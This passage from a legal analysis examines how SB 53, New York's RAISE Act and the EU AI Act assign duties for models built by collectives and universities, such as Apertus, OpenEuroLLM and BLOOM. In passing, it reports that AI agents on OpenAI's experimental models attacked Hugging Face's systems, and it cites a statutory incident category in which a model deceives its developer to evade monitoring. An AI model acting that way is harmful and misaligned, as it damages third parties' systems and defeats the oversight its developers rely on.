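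This narrower interpretation creates a gap for models trained in relay. One group might train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publish it, and another might continue training it with 6 × 10^25 more. The resulting model is above the threshold, but neither group has used enough compute to be its developer. In New York, the two groups might count as one person if they planned the relay together, but they were hardly acting in concert if the second group simply found the model online.

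Reinforcement learning can also raise the total, because the operations used to produce answers arguably should count as "computing for" reinforcement learning. If they do, a project that uses 2 × 10^25 operations to adjust weights and four times as many to produce answers, the same ratio as INTELLECT-2, has used 10^26 in all. Most of those operations would have come from contributors who did not adjust the weights.

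### New York's reach and exemptions

The RAISE Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A training run spread over the internet could easily meet this condition, because one contributor in Brooklyn may be enough for the model to have been developed partly in New York. A coordinator that doesn't check identities may not know where its contributors are. Putting the weights on a public site where New Yorkers can download them would probably count as deployment in the state. SB 53 has no comparable clause, so how far it applies outside California depends on general legal principles.

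The New York State Senate text exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York state", to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed venture that provides computing power for research. A university in Boston or Zurich cannot rely on the university exemption. Because that exemption covers only academic research, its application could also be disputed when a university helps build a model that companies will use commercially.

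Each exemption covers only the institution itself, so a company that joined a university project would not be protected by its partner's status. If the Buffalo university coordinated the hypothetical run, New York could not treat the university as the developer. But the 300 contributors would still have used 1.15 × 10^26 operations, so as a group they could be a frontier developer even without the university. SB 53 has no exemption for universities, so the university could still be a frontier developer in California.

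### Duties of small and large developers

A frontier developer's duties depend mainly on its revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Several of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which both laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of the listed kinds of model behavior, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from such a risk, a death or injury after someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of the model, and some cases in which a model deceives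 its developer to evade monitoring.

| Duty | Who has it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a short transparency report when deploying the model | every frontier developer | yes | yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | every frontier developer | yes | yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | every frontier developer | within 15 days of discovery | within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
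| Alert a suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | every frontier developer | within 24 hours | within 24 hours |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | every frontier developer | yes | not in the act |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | large only | yes | yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | large only | yes | yes |
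| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | large only | normally every three months | normally every three months |
| Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel | large only | yes | not in the act |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | large only | not in the act | yes |

The basic transparency report is brief. It gives the developer's website, a contact method, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. An analysis by the California Assembly calls it a "high-level" report and confirms that developers who meet only the compute threshold must publish one. A summary in the National Law Review lists it among the duties that already apply to frontier developers of every size.

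Participants in a shared training run do not trigger this report by passing weights to each other. Deploying means making a model available to a third party, and both laws exclude access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. Uploading the finished weights to a public site counts as deploying. But if a contributor published them against the coordinator's wishes, the coordinator could argue that it had not deployed anything.

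Incident reporting could be harder for a group than for a company. New York's 72-hour reporting period can begin when the frontier developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The RAISE Act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, so if all 301 participants are the developer, a volunteer who sees the evidence might start the reporting period for people who have never heard from that volunteer.

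### Penalties

In both states, the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. New York's attorney general can seek penalties on the same four grounds, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A smaller developer that hides an incident also breaks the law in either state, but these clauses set no penalty for it.

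The RAISE Act's registration requirement and the attorney general's penalties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, but the Act's basic duties have no revenue threshold. Press reports can obscure this difference. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), for example, describes the Act as covering companies above the $500 million threshold.

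Under SB 53, an employee responsible for managing safety risks can sue any frontier developer, even a small one, for retaliation. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees. This protection covers only employees, so a volunteer who reported a risk could not use it.

New York's RAISE Act also has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, which the regulator can charge when "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without the required disclosure statement. The Act defines "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model", so the clause, read alone, might reach a small group with a very large model. It probably does not, because only large developers have to file a statement.

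Other laws may fill part of the gap, since both statutes leave existing duties in place. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after agents running on the company's experimental models attacked Hugging Face's systems. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision, not SB 53. Neither depends on a developer's revenue or the number of training operations. But unfair competition law concerns business practices, and a volunteer project could argue that it does not conduct business.

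The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", which are placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. California could use the same kind of placeholder to sue a collective before it knew all the members. It would still be difficult to find out what happened. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations, and a collective, unlike OpenAI, may have no office that can receive a subpoena.

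### A collective without revenue

In the invented run, the coordinator is a small non-profit. If it is the frontier developer, it must publish the short report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it is not a large frontier developer and the main penalties do not apply. If the largest contributor has revenue of $2 billion, it has enough revenue to be a large frontier developer, but it used only a tenth of the computing power needed to be a frontier developer.

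Treating the group as the developer does not clearly change whether the developer counts as large. The group has no income of its own, and the rich contributor's revenue counts only if that company is an affiliate. Affiliation requires control, and supplying 8% of the computing power is not control. A state lawyer might argue that the group's revenue is the sum of its members' revenues. Neither law rules this out, but a volunteer project could then become a large frontier developer because one big company lent it a few machines.

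The laws do not define "gross revenues" either, so it is uncertain whether research grants or the crypto tokens that some projects issue count. A new project has no revenue in the preceding calendar year, whatever it earns later.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a collective can build. The hypothetical run would need roughly $420 million worth of computing, assuming the pace of Covenant-72B's network and Macrocosmos's price for that network's chips. Donors could supply all of it even if the project had no revenue. A company would normally need investors or customers to pay for that much computing, and its revenue might soon make it a large developer.

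In its findings, the California Legislature describes tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and acknowledges that models from such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. Legislators were thinking of companies that are behind because they have little money, and the findings do not discuss a group with no money and a model at the frontier. Neither California's law nor New York's places duties on those who only supply the computers. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters.

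### Registration in New York

From 1 January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the developer's names, addresses and three points of contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded one must list only those who own at least half.

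The developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model is transferred. A transfer is easy to identify when one company sells a model to another. It is harder to say who owns a model that hundreds of people trained and then released under a license allowing anyone to copy it. If the startup that coordinated the training closes and a foundation takes over the project's name and website, ownership of the model may or may not have changed.

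Few collectives will face that problem soon, because only large developers file. For the same reason, the list of registered developers that the regulator must publish will not help the public identify who is behind a volunteer model.

New York has begun preparing to enforce the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that an office of the Department of Financial Services has opened registration and that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. The office can also write rules to implement the act, so it could explain, without new legislation, what "acting in concert" means or whose computing power a coordinator uses.

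### Possible changes to the definitions

California's procedure is slower. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but in the final version only the Legislature can change them.

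The California Department of Technology used its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page to invite comments from the public, including the open-source community, until 1 June 2026. The department must consider how early a person can tell whether the definition applies, how complicated it is to work that out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Permissionless training does badly on the first two points, because the total is unknown at the start and the answer depends on disputed words like "use" and "person". Outside verification may be easier than for a company's run, because some shared runs have public records that anyone can use to estimate the total. As of August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no recommendations filed.

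Other states and Congress may also change the rules. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois is the third state to enact a law on frontier models, and Chip Dispatch reports that the law takes effect in 2027. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act seem to fit that description.

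In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill's requirements would vary with the developer's size. A collective without revenue might therefore have lighter duties again.

As of December 2026, Congress did not appear to have displaced California's or New York's law, and no court appeared to have ruled on who counts as a frontier developer. None of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

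If Congress adopts its own definition, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Department of Technology must also align its recommendations with the federal definition, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

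## Apertus and OpenEuroLLM, models built by several institutions

Apertus took more computing power to train than the other collaborative models described so far, and it is unusual in having a declared provider. Its makers named the "Swiss National AI Institute" as the provider on the EU's form for describing training data. Two universities founded this institute, and it may not be a legal person separate from them. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium with EU funding, has an official coordinator that is certainly a legal person. But a coordinator's formal job is to manage a grant, so it may not be the provider of the consortium's models.

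### Who made Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, lead the Swiss AI Initiative, the research program that produced Apertus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues name Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich as the project leads. All 17 members of the core team belong to one or both universities. The other contributors include people from six more universities and research institutes. Two lawyers from the firm Vischer served as advisers.

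The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano provided the computing power with its Alps supercomputer. The main training run of the 70-billion-parameter model took about six million GPU hours, on up to 4,096 chips at a time. CSCS also employed 15 of the 16 people on the infrastructure team, which worked around a faulty chip driver and patched the operating system to keep the run stable. CSCS is not clearly a third independent partner, though, since EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* describes it as the supercomputing center "of ETH Zurich".

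CSCS also counts as a funder, because it contributed more than 10 million GPU hours to Apertus and related research. The ETH Board, which oversees both universities, allocated 20 million Swiss francs to the Swiss AI Initiative for 2025 to 2028. The telecommunications company Swisscom describes itself as a strategic partner, contributes funding and offers the model to its business customers. The technical report lists no Swisscom staff among its authors, so the company looks like a funder and a later supplier, not a developer.

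EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS jointly announced the first release of Apertus in September 2025 and, according to EPFL's announcement, version 1.5 in July 2026. The weights for both versions were posted on Hugging Face under an account called "swiss-ai".

### One model under several names

The Swiss National AI Institute completed the *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which the EU AI Act requires of every provider, for Apertus version 1.5. In the first field, for the provider's name and contact details, the institute entered its own name, a web address and an email address. The web address leads to the site of the Swiss AI Initiative, where the copyright line on the *About Apertus* page lists two other bodies, the ETH AI Center and the EPFL AI Center.

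| Place | Name given |
|---|---|
| Training-content summary for version 1.5 | Swiss National AI Institute |
| Announcements of both releases | EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS |
| Technical report for version 1.0 | Project Apertus |
| Account that hosts the weights | swiss-ai |
| Copyright line on the project's website | ETH AI Center and EPFL AI Center |

The evidence about the first release is less direct. A mirrored copy of a 2025 model card (the page that describes a model to its users) mentions data-protection requests addressed to "SNAI as the developer of the Apertus LLM", where SNAI is the institute's abbreviation. The card now on Hugging Face, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, has "us" instead of "SNAI" in the same sentence. The institute therefore seems to have regarded itself as the developer from early on, but neither card shows whom the September 2025 training summary named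 as provider.

### Whether the institute fits the definition

Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, whether a party is a provider depends on what it did, not on what it wrote in a form. The Commission could therefore accept the institute's answer or examine the facts itself.

The institute is at least a body. If it is not a legal person, it can meet the definition only as an "other body", and the scope of that term is uncertain.

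The institute fits the development element well. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the institute operates the initiative that built the model. The universities employ the researchers, but it is enough that the institute had the model developed.

The institute gave 14 July 2026 as the date on which it placed version 1.5 on the EU market, which makes it hard to argue later that a free academic release does not count as placing a model on the market. However, the page for Hack Apertus, a hackathon built around the model, gives the release date as 24 July. The difference matters because the summary is due before a model reaches the market, and the institute last updated its summary on 17 July, between the two dates. An earlier version of the summary may already have been online.

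Other organizations supply Apertus too. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* describes the group as the model's official international deployer, with computing clusters in more than five countries. That role does not make Public AI the model's provider if Apertus was uploaded to Hugging Face before Public AI deployed it.

The institute fits the "own name or trademark" criterion least well. Its name appears in the legal paperwork, but the public knows the model as Apertus, and the three institutions that announced it used their own names. A regulator that looked only at the launch might conclude that EPFL and ETH Zurich were the providers. The institute could reply that it is the name under which those two universities do this work. That is reasonable, but it concedes that the model is the universities' work.

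### Who would answer for the institute

The executive boards of ETH Zurich and EPFL approved the creation of the Swiss National AI Institute, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Researchers from the two universities have equal numbers of seats on the institute's governing bodies, and it has two executive co-directors, one from each university's AI center. The announcement covers funding and management in some detail but mentions no statutes, registration or separate legal form. The institute's entry on b2match, a networking site, calls it "a partnership between the ETH AI Center and the EPFL AI Center".

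This evidence is not conclusive, and "partnership" on a networking site may just mean cooperation. But a body that two university centers run together, with staff and money from their parent institutions, is more likely to be a shared project than a legal person. The "Swiss AI Initiative" is even less likely to be one, since the name refers to a research program that the institute operates.

If the institute has no legal personality, it probably cannot own assets or pay a fine. ETH Zurich and EPFL, both legal persons under Swiss federal law, are the obvious parties to answer for it, but it is unclear how responsibility would divide between them. The Commission usually looks to the coordinator, which works only if there is a single one, and these two universities deliberately share the leadership.

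A case can be made for either university. ETH Zurich has the supercomputing center and one of the three project leads, while EPFL has the other two leads and most of the core team. The Commission might avoid the choice by treating both universities together as the provider, although none of its examples does this. Swiss private law could help if it applied. Under that law, parties who pursue a common aim without founding a company may form a "simple partnership", and the partners are generally jointly liable for debts they take on together. It is unclear whether that liability would extend to a fine under EU law.

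The maximum fine of €15 million would use up most of the money the ETH Board has allocated to the initiative for four years.

The uncertainty may do little practical harm. Both universities publicly claim the model, both are easy to find, and neither could plausibly deny involvement. A letter to the address in the summary would probably reach someone able to answer it. The arrangement would offer less protection if the partners had a dispute or one left the project.

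### The unfilled representative field

The summary's next field is for the name and contact details of the provider's representative in the EU. It still contains the template's instruction that the field applies only to providers established outside the EU. The institute is in Switzerland, so the field appears to apply.

This may not be a breach, because a provider whose model qualifies for the open-source exemption does not need a representative. There is a strong case that Apertus qualifies, since its makers publish the weights, the code and the means to rebuild the training data, and release the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. But a reader cannot tell from the unchanged template text whether the institute decided that it was exempt or overlooked the field.

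Version 1.5's acceptable-use policy may weaken the claim to the exemption. To download the model, users must accept the policy as well as the license, and share their email address and username, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. If the AI Office thought the policy went beyond the narrow safety restrictions that an open license may contain, the institute would have to appoint a representative and provide the full technical documentation.

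### How outsiders graded the summary

Someone did the work that the law requires of a provider, whether or not the institute is the right party. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a method for grading these summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which now publishes the grades. Each summary receives one grade for transparency, which covers matters such as clarity and completeness, and another for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

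The September 2025 summary scored 92.9% (A) for transparency and 97.1% (A+) for usefulness. According to the AI Accountability Lab, these were the highest scores of any summary published before or during its initial research.

Version 1.5 did much worse at first. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment from August, gave its summary 54.2% and 61.0%, a C and a C+. The main reason was that the institute had ticked "yes" when asked whether it or anyone acting for it had used crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) but gave no details, so that part of the summary scored close to zero. The lab found the summary otherwise to be of largely the same standard as the first one. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an overview of all the grades, listed version 1.5 at B+ and A+.

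OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+ in the same overview, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+. Both models have a clear provider. A group with an uncertain legal form can therefore document its data better than a large company does, at least when it has a policy of using only public data and a stable team to write the documentation.

The grades do not measure whether the right party signed the form. The lab lists the provider of both versions as the "Swiss AI Initiative", although the first field of the summary for version 1.5 names the institute. If specialists who have read the summary closely use a different name, a rights holder looking for someone to complain to could easily do the same.

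### How close Apertus is to the systemic-risk threshold

Apertus would normally lose the open-source exemption if its training compute passed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's simple formula puts the larger version 1.5 model at 7.1 × 10^24. The more detailed calculation that Hernández-Cano and colleagues made for version 1.0, scaled up from 15 to 17 trillion tokens, gives a higher figure:

6.74 × 10^24 × 17 / 15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

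This is about three-quarters of the threshold. If the true figure were 30% higher, it would be 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The estimate also leaves out fine-tuning and any computation used to generate synthetic training data, both of which count according to the Act's recitals. These are usually small compared with the main run, so version 1.5 is probably still under 10^25, but not by much.

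At this rate, training on about five trillion more tokens would put the model over the systemic-risk threshold. Version 1.5 added two trillion, so three more updates of that size would be enough. The team plans regular releases with growing capabilities, and it has already extended the training of version 1.0 from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. A similar extension could now move the model into the systemic-risk class, and the institute would then have to notify the Commission and appoint an EU representative.

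The total also matters if the provider changes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a newcomer that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. The additional training for version 1.5 used about 13% of the original amount for the large model and 27% for the small one. If a different university had done that work alone, it would probably not have become the provider, and the duties would have stayed with whoever was responsible for version 1.0.

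### OpenEuroLLM and its coordinator

OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025, partly funded by the EU's Digital Europe Programme. It aims to build open language models that cover all official EU languages. Its 20 members at launch included universities, companies such as AMD Silo AI and Aleph Alpha, and public computing centers such as the one in Barcelona. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project. Jan Hajič, a computational linguist there, and Peter Sarlin of AMD Silo AI led it at launch.

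Charles University is the coordinator of OpenEuroLLM. Under the standard EU grant agreement, the coordinator deals with the funding body on behalf of the other members. It monitors progress, passes on messages, submits the reports and distributes the money. It does not have to write code, choose data, train anything or control the finished weights, but on a quick reading of the Commission's guidelines, the role makes the university the provider of an OpenEuroLLM model.

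The agreement makes all the members jointly responsible for the technical work rather than putting the coordinator in charge of it. If one member fails to do its part, the others must make sure that somebody does it. A coordinator can remind a partner that a report is late, but it may have no power to stop that partner from uploading a model.

As in the Kestrel example, one member might direct the training and another control the release, while a third is the named coordinator. If the Commission meant the named coordinator, the provider could not describe the training run without asking its partners.

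"Coordinator" in the guidelines is better interpreted as whoever directed the development and decided on the release. The grant agreement is then evidence of who that was, though fairly weak evidence if the grant coordinator only administered the money. There are still practical reasons to contact the grant coordinator first. It is a legal person, it is named in a public contract, and it already collects information from every member. If it is based in the EU, as Charles University is, it also needs no representative there. But these reasons do not make it a provider under the definition.

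Charles University administers the project, and its own researchers also work on language models. This strengthens the case for treating it as the provider, but how much depends on what it does for a particular model. Because the project has 20 members, the provider could also differ from one of its models to another.

No OpenEuroLLM model appears among the 80 training summaries that the AI Accountability Lab had found by early December 2026, or among the 46 models that it believed should have had one. A small research model might not need a summary. For example, training a model with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, under the EU's first threshold.

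The same list gives Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs as the provider of PLLuM, a Polish model family that several research institutions built with public money. The lab's labels do not always match the documents, as Apertus shows. But if this one is right, the body that paid for the model took on the provider's role, which fits the part of the definition about having a model developed. OpenEuroLLM's members could similarly name a provider in advance, choosing whichever of them will control the release.

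### The same projects under American law

California and New York would not treat any Apertus model as a frontier model, since version 1.5 used about a thirteenth of the 10^26 operations that both laws require. If a later version passed that threshold, its developer under both laws would depend on who trained the model and used the computing power, regardless of the name on the EU form. ETH Zurich and EPFL would be the most likely candidates, since staff from both directed the training run on an ETH Zurich machine. Neither state exempts foreign universities, though the two institutions might argue in New York that they are public bodies and therefore not "persons" under the act. Each has an annual budget well above $500 million, most of it from the Swiss government. If a court counted that public funding as "gross revenues", they would be large frontier developers and face penalties that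 a volunteer project would escape.

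## BLOOM, a model built by research volunteers

Apertus and OpenEuroLLM have universities behind them that can respond to a regulator. BLOOM came from BigScience, a research workshop that never became a legal person. BigScience held its closing event in May 2022, about six weeks before it released the model. The EU had not yet adopted the AI Act at the time, but BLOOM is still on Hugging Face, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It therefore still matters whether BLOOM has a provider and who that is.

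### How BigScience worked

The project grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and two people from the public bodies behind the French supercomputer Jean Zay. GENCI owns the machine, and IDRIS, a computing center of the national research organization CNRS, operates it. According to BigScience's *Short history*, Hugging Face's science team and French researchers joined the talks, which led to an application in February 2021 for 5 million hours of computing time, which GENCI granted. *BLOOM* reports that training the final model took about 1.1 million of those hours over three and a half months.

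More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, could trace direct contributions to only 365 of them. The participants organized themselves into 30 working groups and tried to decide by consensus. Most seem to have been unpaid, although only 24 people answered the survey that asked about this.

The organizers considered several times whether to found a legal entity. It could have raised money and hired staff, but setting it up would have taken too long. Staying informal also let researchers from companies take part without asking their managers to approve membership of a consortium. But BigScience could not pay contributors or cover costs such as data licenses, and companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to join.

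Hugging Face made up for much of this. It hosted the project's internal discussions and supplied two program managers, one of them full-time. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, the company often used its own resources to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked at Hugging Face, doubt that the project would have achieved as much without that help.

The company's name is less prominent on the finished model. BigScience (2022) issued the license in the name of "the participants of BigScience", and its model card lists "BigScience" as the developer. The weights are on an account called "BigScience Workshop", which BigScience labels a non-profit.

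### Who could be the provider

A provider must develop a model or have it developed, and place it on the market under its own name. Hugging Face is the strongest candidate if the European Commission follows its own guidelines, under which the coordinator of a collaborative is usually the provider. CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* describes the company as having launched BigScience, and Wolf was the workshop's general chair. A Hugging Face employee also uploaded the license text, according to the file history on BigScience's account. The company's work organizing the project supports treating it as the provider, but its hosting of the weights does not, because hosting a repository does not by itself make a company a provider.

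Hugging Face could reply that it supported a group that made its own decisions. *BLOOM* credits BigScience with coordinating the development, and the working groups settled most technical matters. The model also doesn't carry the company's name, though the project's website uses a Hugging Face address. These are fair points, but the company did more than host the group, because it supplied the chair, the program managers and the resources to meet deadlines.

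The workshop fits the name condition better. It also developed the model, and the French research minister at the time called it a "consortium", a word the Commission uses in its example. But it can be a provider only if the Act's phrase "other body" covers a group with no legal existence. Its membership is also hard to determine. About 260 people sat on its scientific steering committee early on, 365 made traceable contributions, 328 were members of its Hugging Face account when the page was captured, and more than 1,200 registered.

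GENCI and IDRIS had more influence than a typical funder. BigScience's *Organization* let a committee of the supercomputer's stakeholders veto, by a two-thirds majority, how the project used the machine and what data passed through it. IDRIS staff also helped with the engineering. But the veto did not cover the model's release, and GENCI granted computing time to people who had asked for it rather than ordering a model. Neither body published BLOOM under its own name.

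The case for treating the individual researchers as BLOOM's suppliers rests mostly on the license. It makes the participants the licensor, and each contributor separately grants users the right to copy and change the model, so someone could argue that hundreds of people supplied BLOOM together. But the license deals with copyright and patents, and a researcher who prepared Basque text or tested the model's translations did not place it on the market under their own name. The license also excludes contributors' liability to users for damages, but that clause does not bind the Commission. Whether members are responsible for a group that has no legal form is a separate question.

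### When a free release is a commercial activity

None of the candidates is a provider unless BLOOM reached the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity". A model given away can still meet this condition, since the Act covers supply free of charge. The European Commission's guidelines refer readers to its *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a general handbook on product law, for what counts as commercial activity.

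According to the handbook, an activity is commercial if the supplier, even a non-profit, provides products in a business-related context. Authorities have to judge each case on factors such as how regularly the supplier provides products, the products' characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count as commercial.

It is hard to judge whether a model is supplied regularly, because a single upload can lead to any number of downloads and the handbook does not explain whether that is one supply or many. If each release counts as one supply, BigScience was an occasional supplier, because it published BLOOM with five smaller versions and a fine-tuned variant and then wound down. Its account lists 162 models, but at least some of them are tests.

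The evidence on intentions is mixed. BigScience told applicants in *How to join* that the goal was "NOT to provide ready-to-use NLP models for production" (NLP is natural language processing, the field of software that handles human language). The model card describes BLOOM as a way to enable public research, but it also lists engineers and the general public among the intended users, and the license lets people offer the model to others as an online service. France's digital minister expected BLOOM to lead to new applications. The minister was not the supplier, though the state had paid for much of the training.

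BigScience estimated that training BLOOM cost the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing, and businesses could build on the model, so it was not a typical hobby project. But a high cost alone does not make a project commercial, since telescopes and other large scientific instruments are expensive too.

Whether BLOOM was supplied commercially depends largely on who supplied it, so a regulator cannot treat the two questions separately. If Hugging Face was the supplier, the release was probably commercial even though it was free, because the company runs a platform for sharing models and a famous free model can attract users to it. A one-off research release by the volunteers as a group would probably not be commercial.

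The Act's exemption for open-source models is some evidence for a broad reading of "commercial", because legislators would not have needed to exempt free models from some duties if every free release fell outside the Act. Under Recital 103, as Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, putting a model on an open repository does not in itself count as making money from it. But that recital concerns who qualifies for the exemption, and a supplier can make no money from a model and still be acting in a business context.

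A non-profit's work can be more than a hobby even if it sells nothing. Suppose an association of volunteers releases a new model every six months, promotes it to businesses and receives donations from three software companies that build products on it. Because its releases are regular and meant for companies, and its funding depends on companies using them, its work is much harder to describe as a hobby than BLOOM.

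The size threshold also leaves out smaller research models. The European Commission had them in mind when it raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP, as a footnote to its guidelines shows. The largest of BLOOM's smaller versions shows the effect. It has about 7.1 billion parameters and saw 341 billion tokens:

6 × 7.1 × 10^9 × 341 × 10^9 ≈ 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is above the draft threshold of 10^22 and below the final one. BLOOM is above both. A volunteer group could cite the footnote as a sign that the Commission did not want to regulate academic research. But the Commission only raised the threshold and did not exempt groups for being non-commercial, so the footnote gives little help to a group whose model is above the final threshold.

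### The exclusion for research

Article 2 of the Act contains two research exclusions. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Had the Act been in force, this exclusion would have covered BigScience's data collection and training, but only until the release. The group also published intermediate versions, saved every 5,000 training steps. Publishing such a version before the final model is ready may end the exclusion early.

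For the largest models, Article 2(8) is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission, which can arise before or during training. BLOOM used about one twenty-fifth of the computing power that triggers that duty, so the conflict would not have affected it.

The exclusion in Article 2(6) can still apply after a model's release if its makers developed it and put it into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 gives respect for the freedom of science as a reason for the exclusion. The wording fits models poorly because the Act defines "putting into service" only for AI systems, meaning products that people can use, and not for the models inside them.

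BLOOM probably wouldn't meet the "sole" requirement. BigScience developed it mainly for research, but its model card offers the intermediate versions "[f]or academic (or any) usage", and the license has no research-only clause. A model that ten linguistics departments shared only among themselves for research, under terms that forbade other uses, would be much more likely to qualify.

A research-only license is risky because the Commission does not accept it as open-source. If a group relies on Article 2(6) and a regulator rejects the argument, the group cannot use the open-source exemption either and owes the full technical documentation. A permissive license keeps the lighter duties available but makes it harder to claim that research was the only purpose.

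A volunteer release can fall outside the provider duties in several ways, and any one of them is enough.

| Fact about the release | Why the duties do not apply | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| The group keeps the model to itself while developing it | Article 2(8) covers work before release | only until July 2022 |
| The group developed the model solely for research and supplies it only for that | Article 2(6) excludes it | probably not |
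| The release is occasional and has no business context | it is not a commercial activity | depends on who the supplier was |
| Training took less than 10^23 FLOP and the model is not unusually general | it is not a general-purpose AI model | no, but true of the smaller versions |

### Who has to act by August 2027

If BLOOM has a provider, that provider must comply with the Act by August 2027 under the transition rule in Article 111(3). The Commission applies the rule to the model's whole life, so having been finished years earlier does not exempt a model from the Act.

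The provider would need at least a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Most of the information already exists. *BLOOM* describes a training collection of 498 datasets in 59 human and programming languages, and BigScience published its data catalog and training log. An outside researcher could draft both documents, but the provider would still be responsible for them and would have to explain any gaps.

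The provider must also supply technical documentation and information for companies that build on BLOOM, unless the model's license exempts it. The license contains 13 restrictions on use, and the Commission accepts only proportionate restrictions aimed at serious risks. A ban on using the model to harm people would probably pass, but other terms seem less likely to. One requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, which has little to do with safety and seems to conflict with the freedom to modify the model. Another gives the licensor the right to restrict misuse remotely, although it is unclear who could now exercise that right for all the participants.

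Nobody has an obvious duty to start this work. The model card lists a group mailing list as the contact, and many participants have presumably changed jobs since 2022. Akiki and colleagues mention successor projects such as BigCode, but a new project with some of the same people does not automatically take over the old one's duties. Hugging Face is in the best position to act, because it still exists and runs the site that hosts the model. It could publish the two documents on the BigScience account and state that doing so is not an admission that it is the provider. Deleting the weights would not undo the 2022 release.

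If no one acts, the Commission would have to decide who the provider is before it could enforce anything. A model from 2022 is unlikely to be a priority for a small enforcement team, so the deadline may well pass without a decision.

### What EleutherAI's incorporation changed

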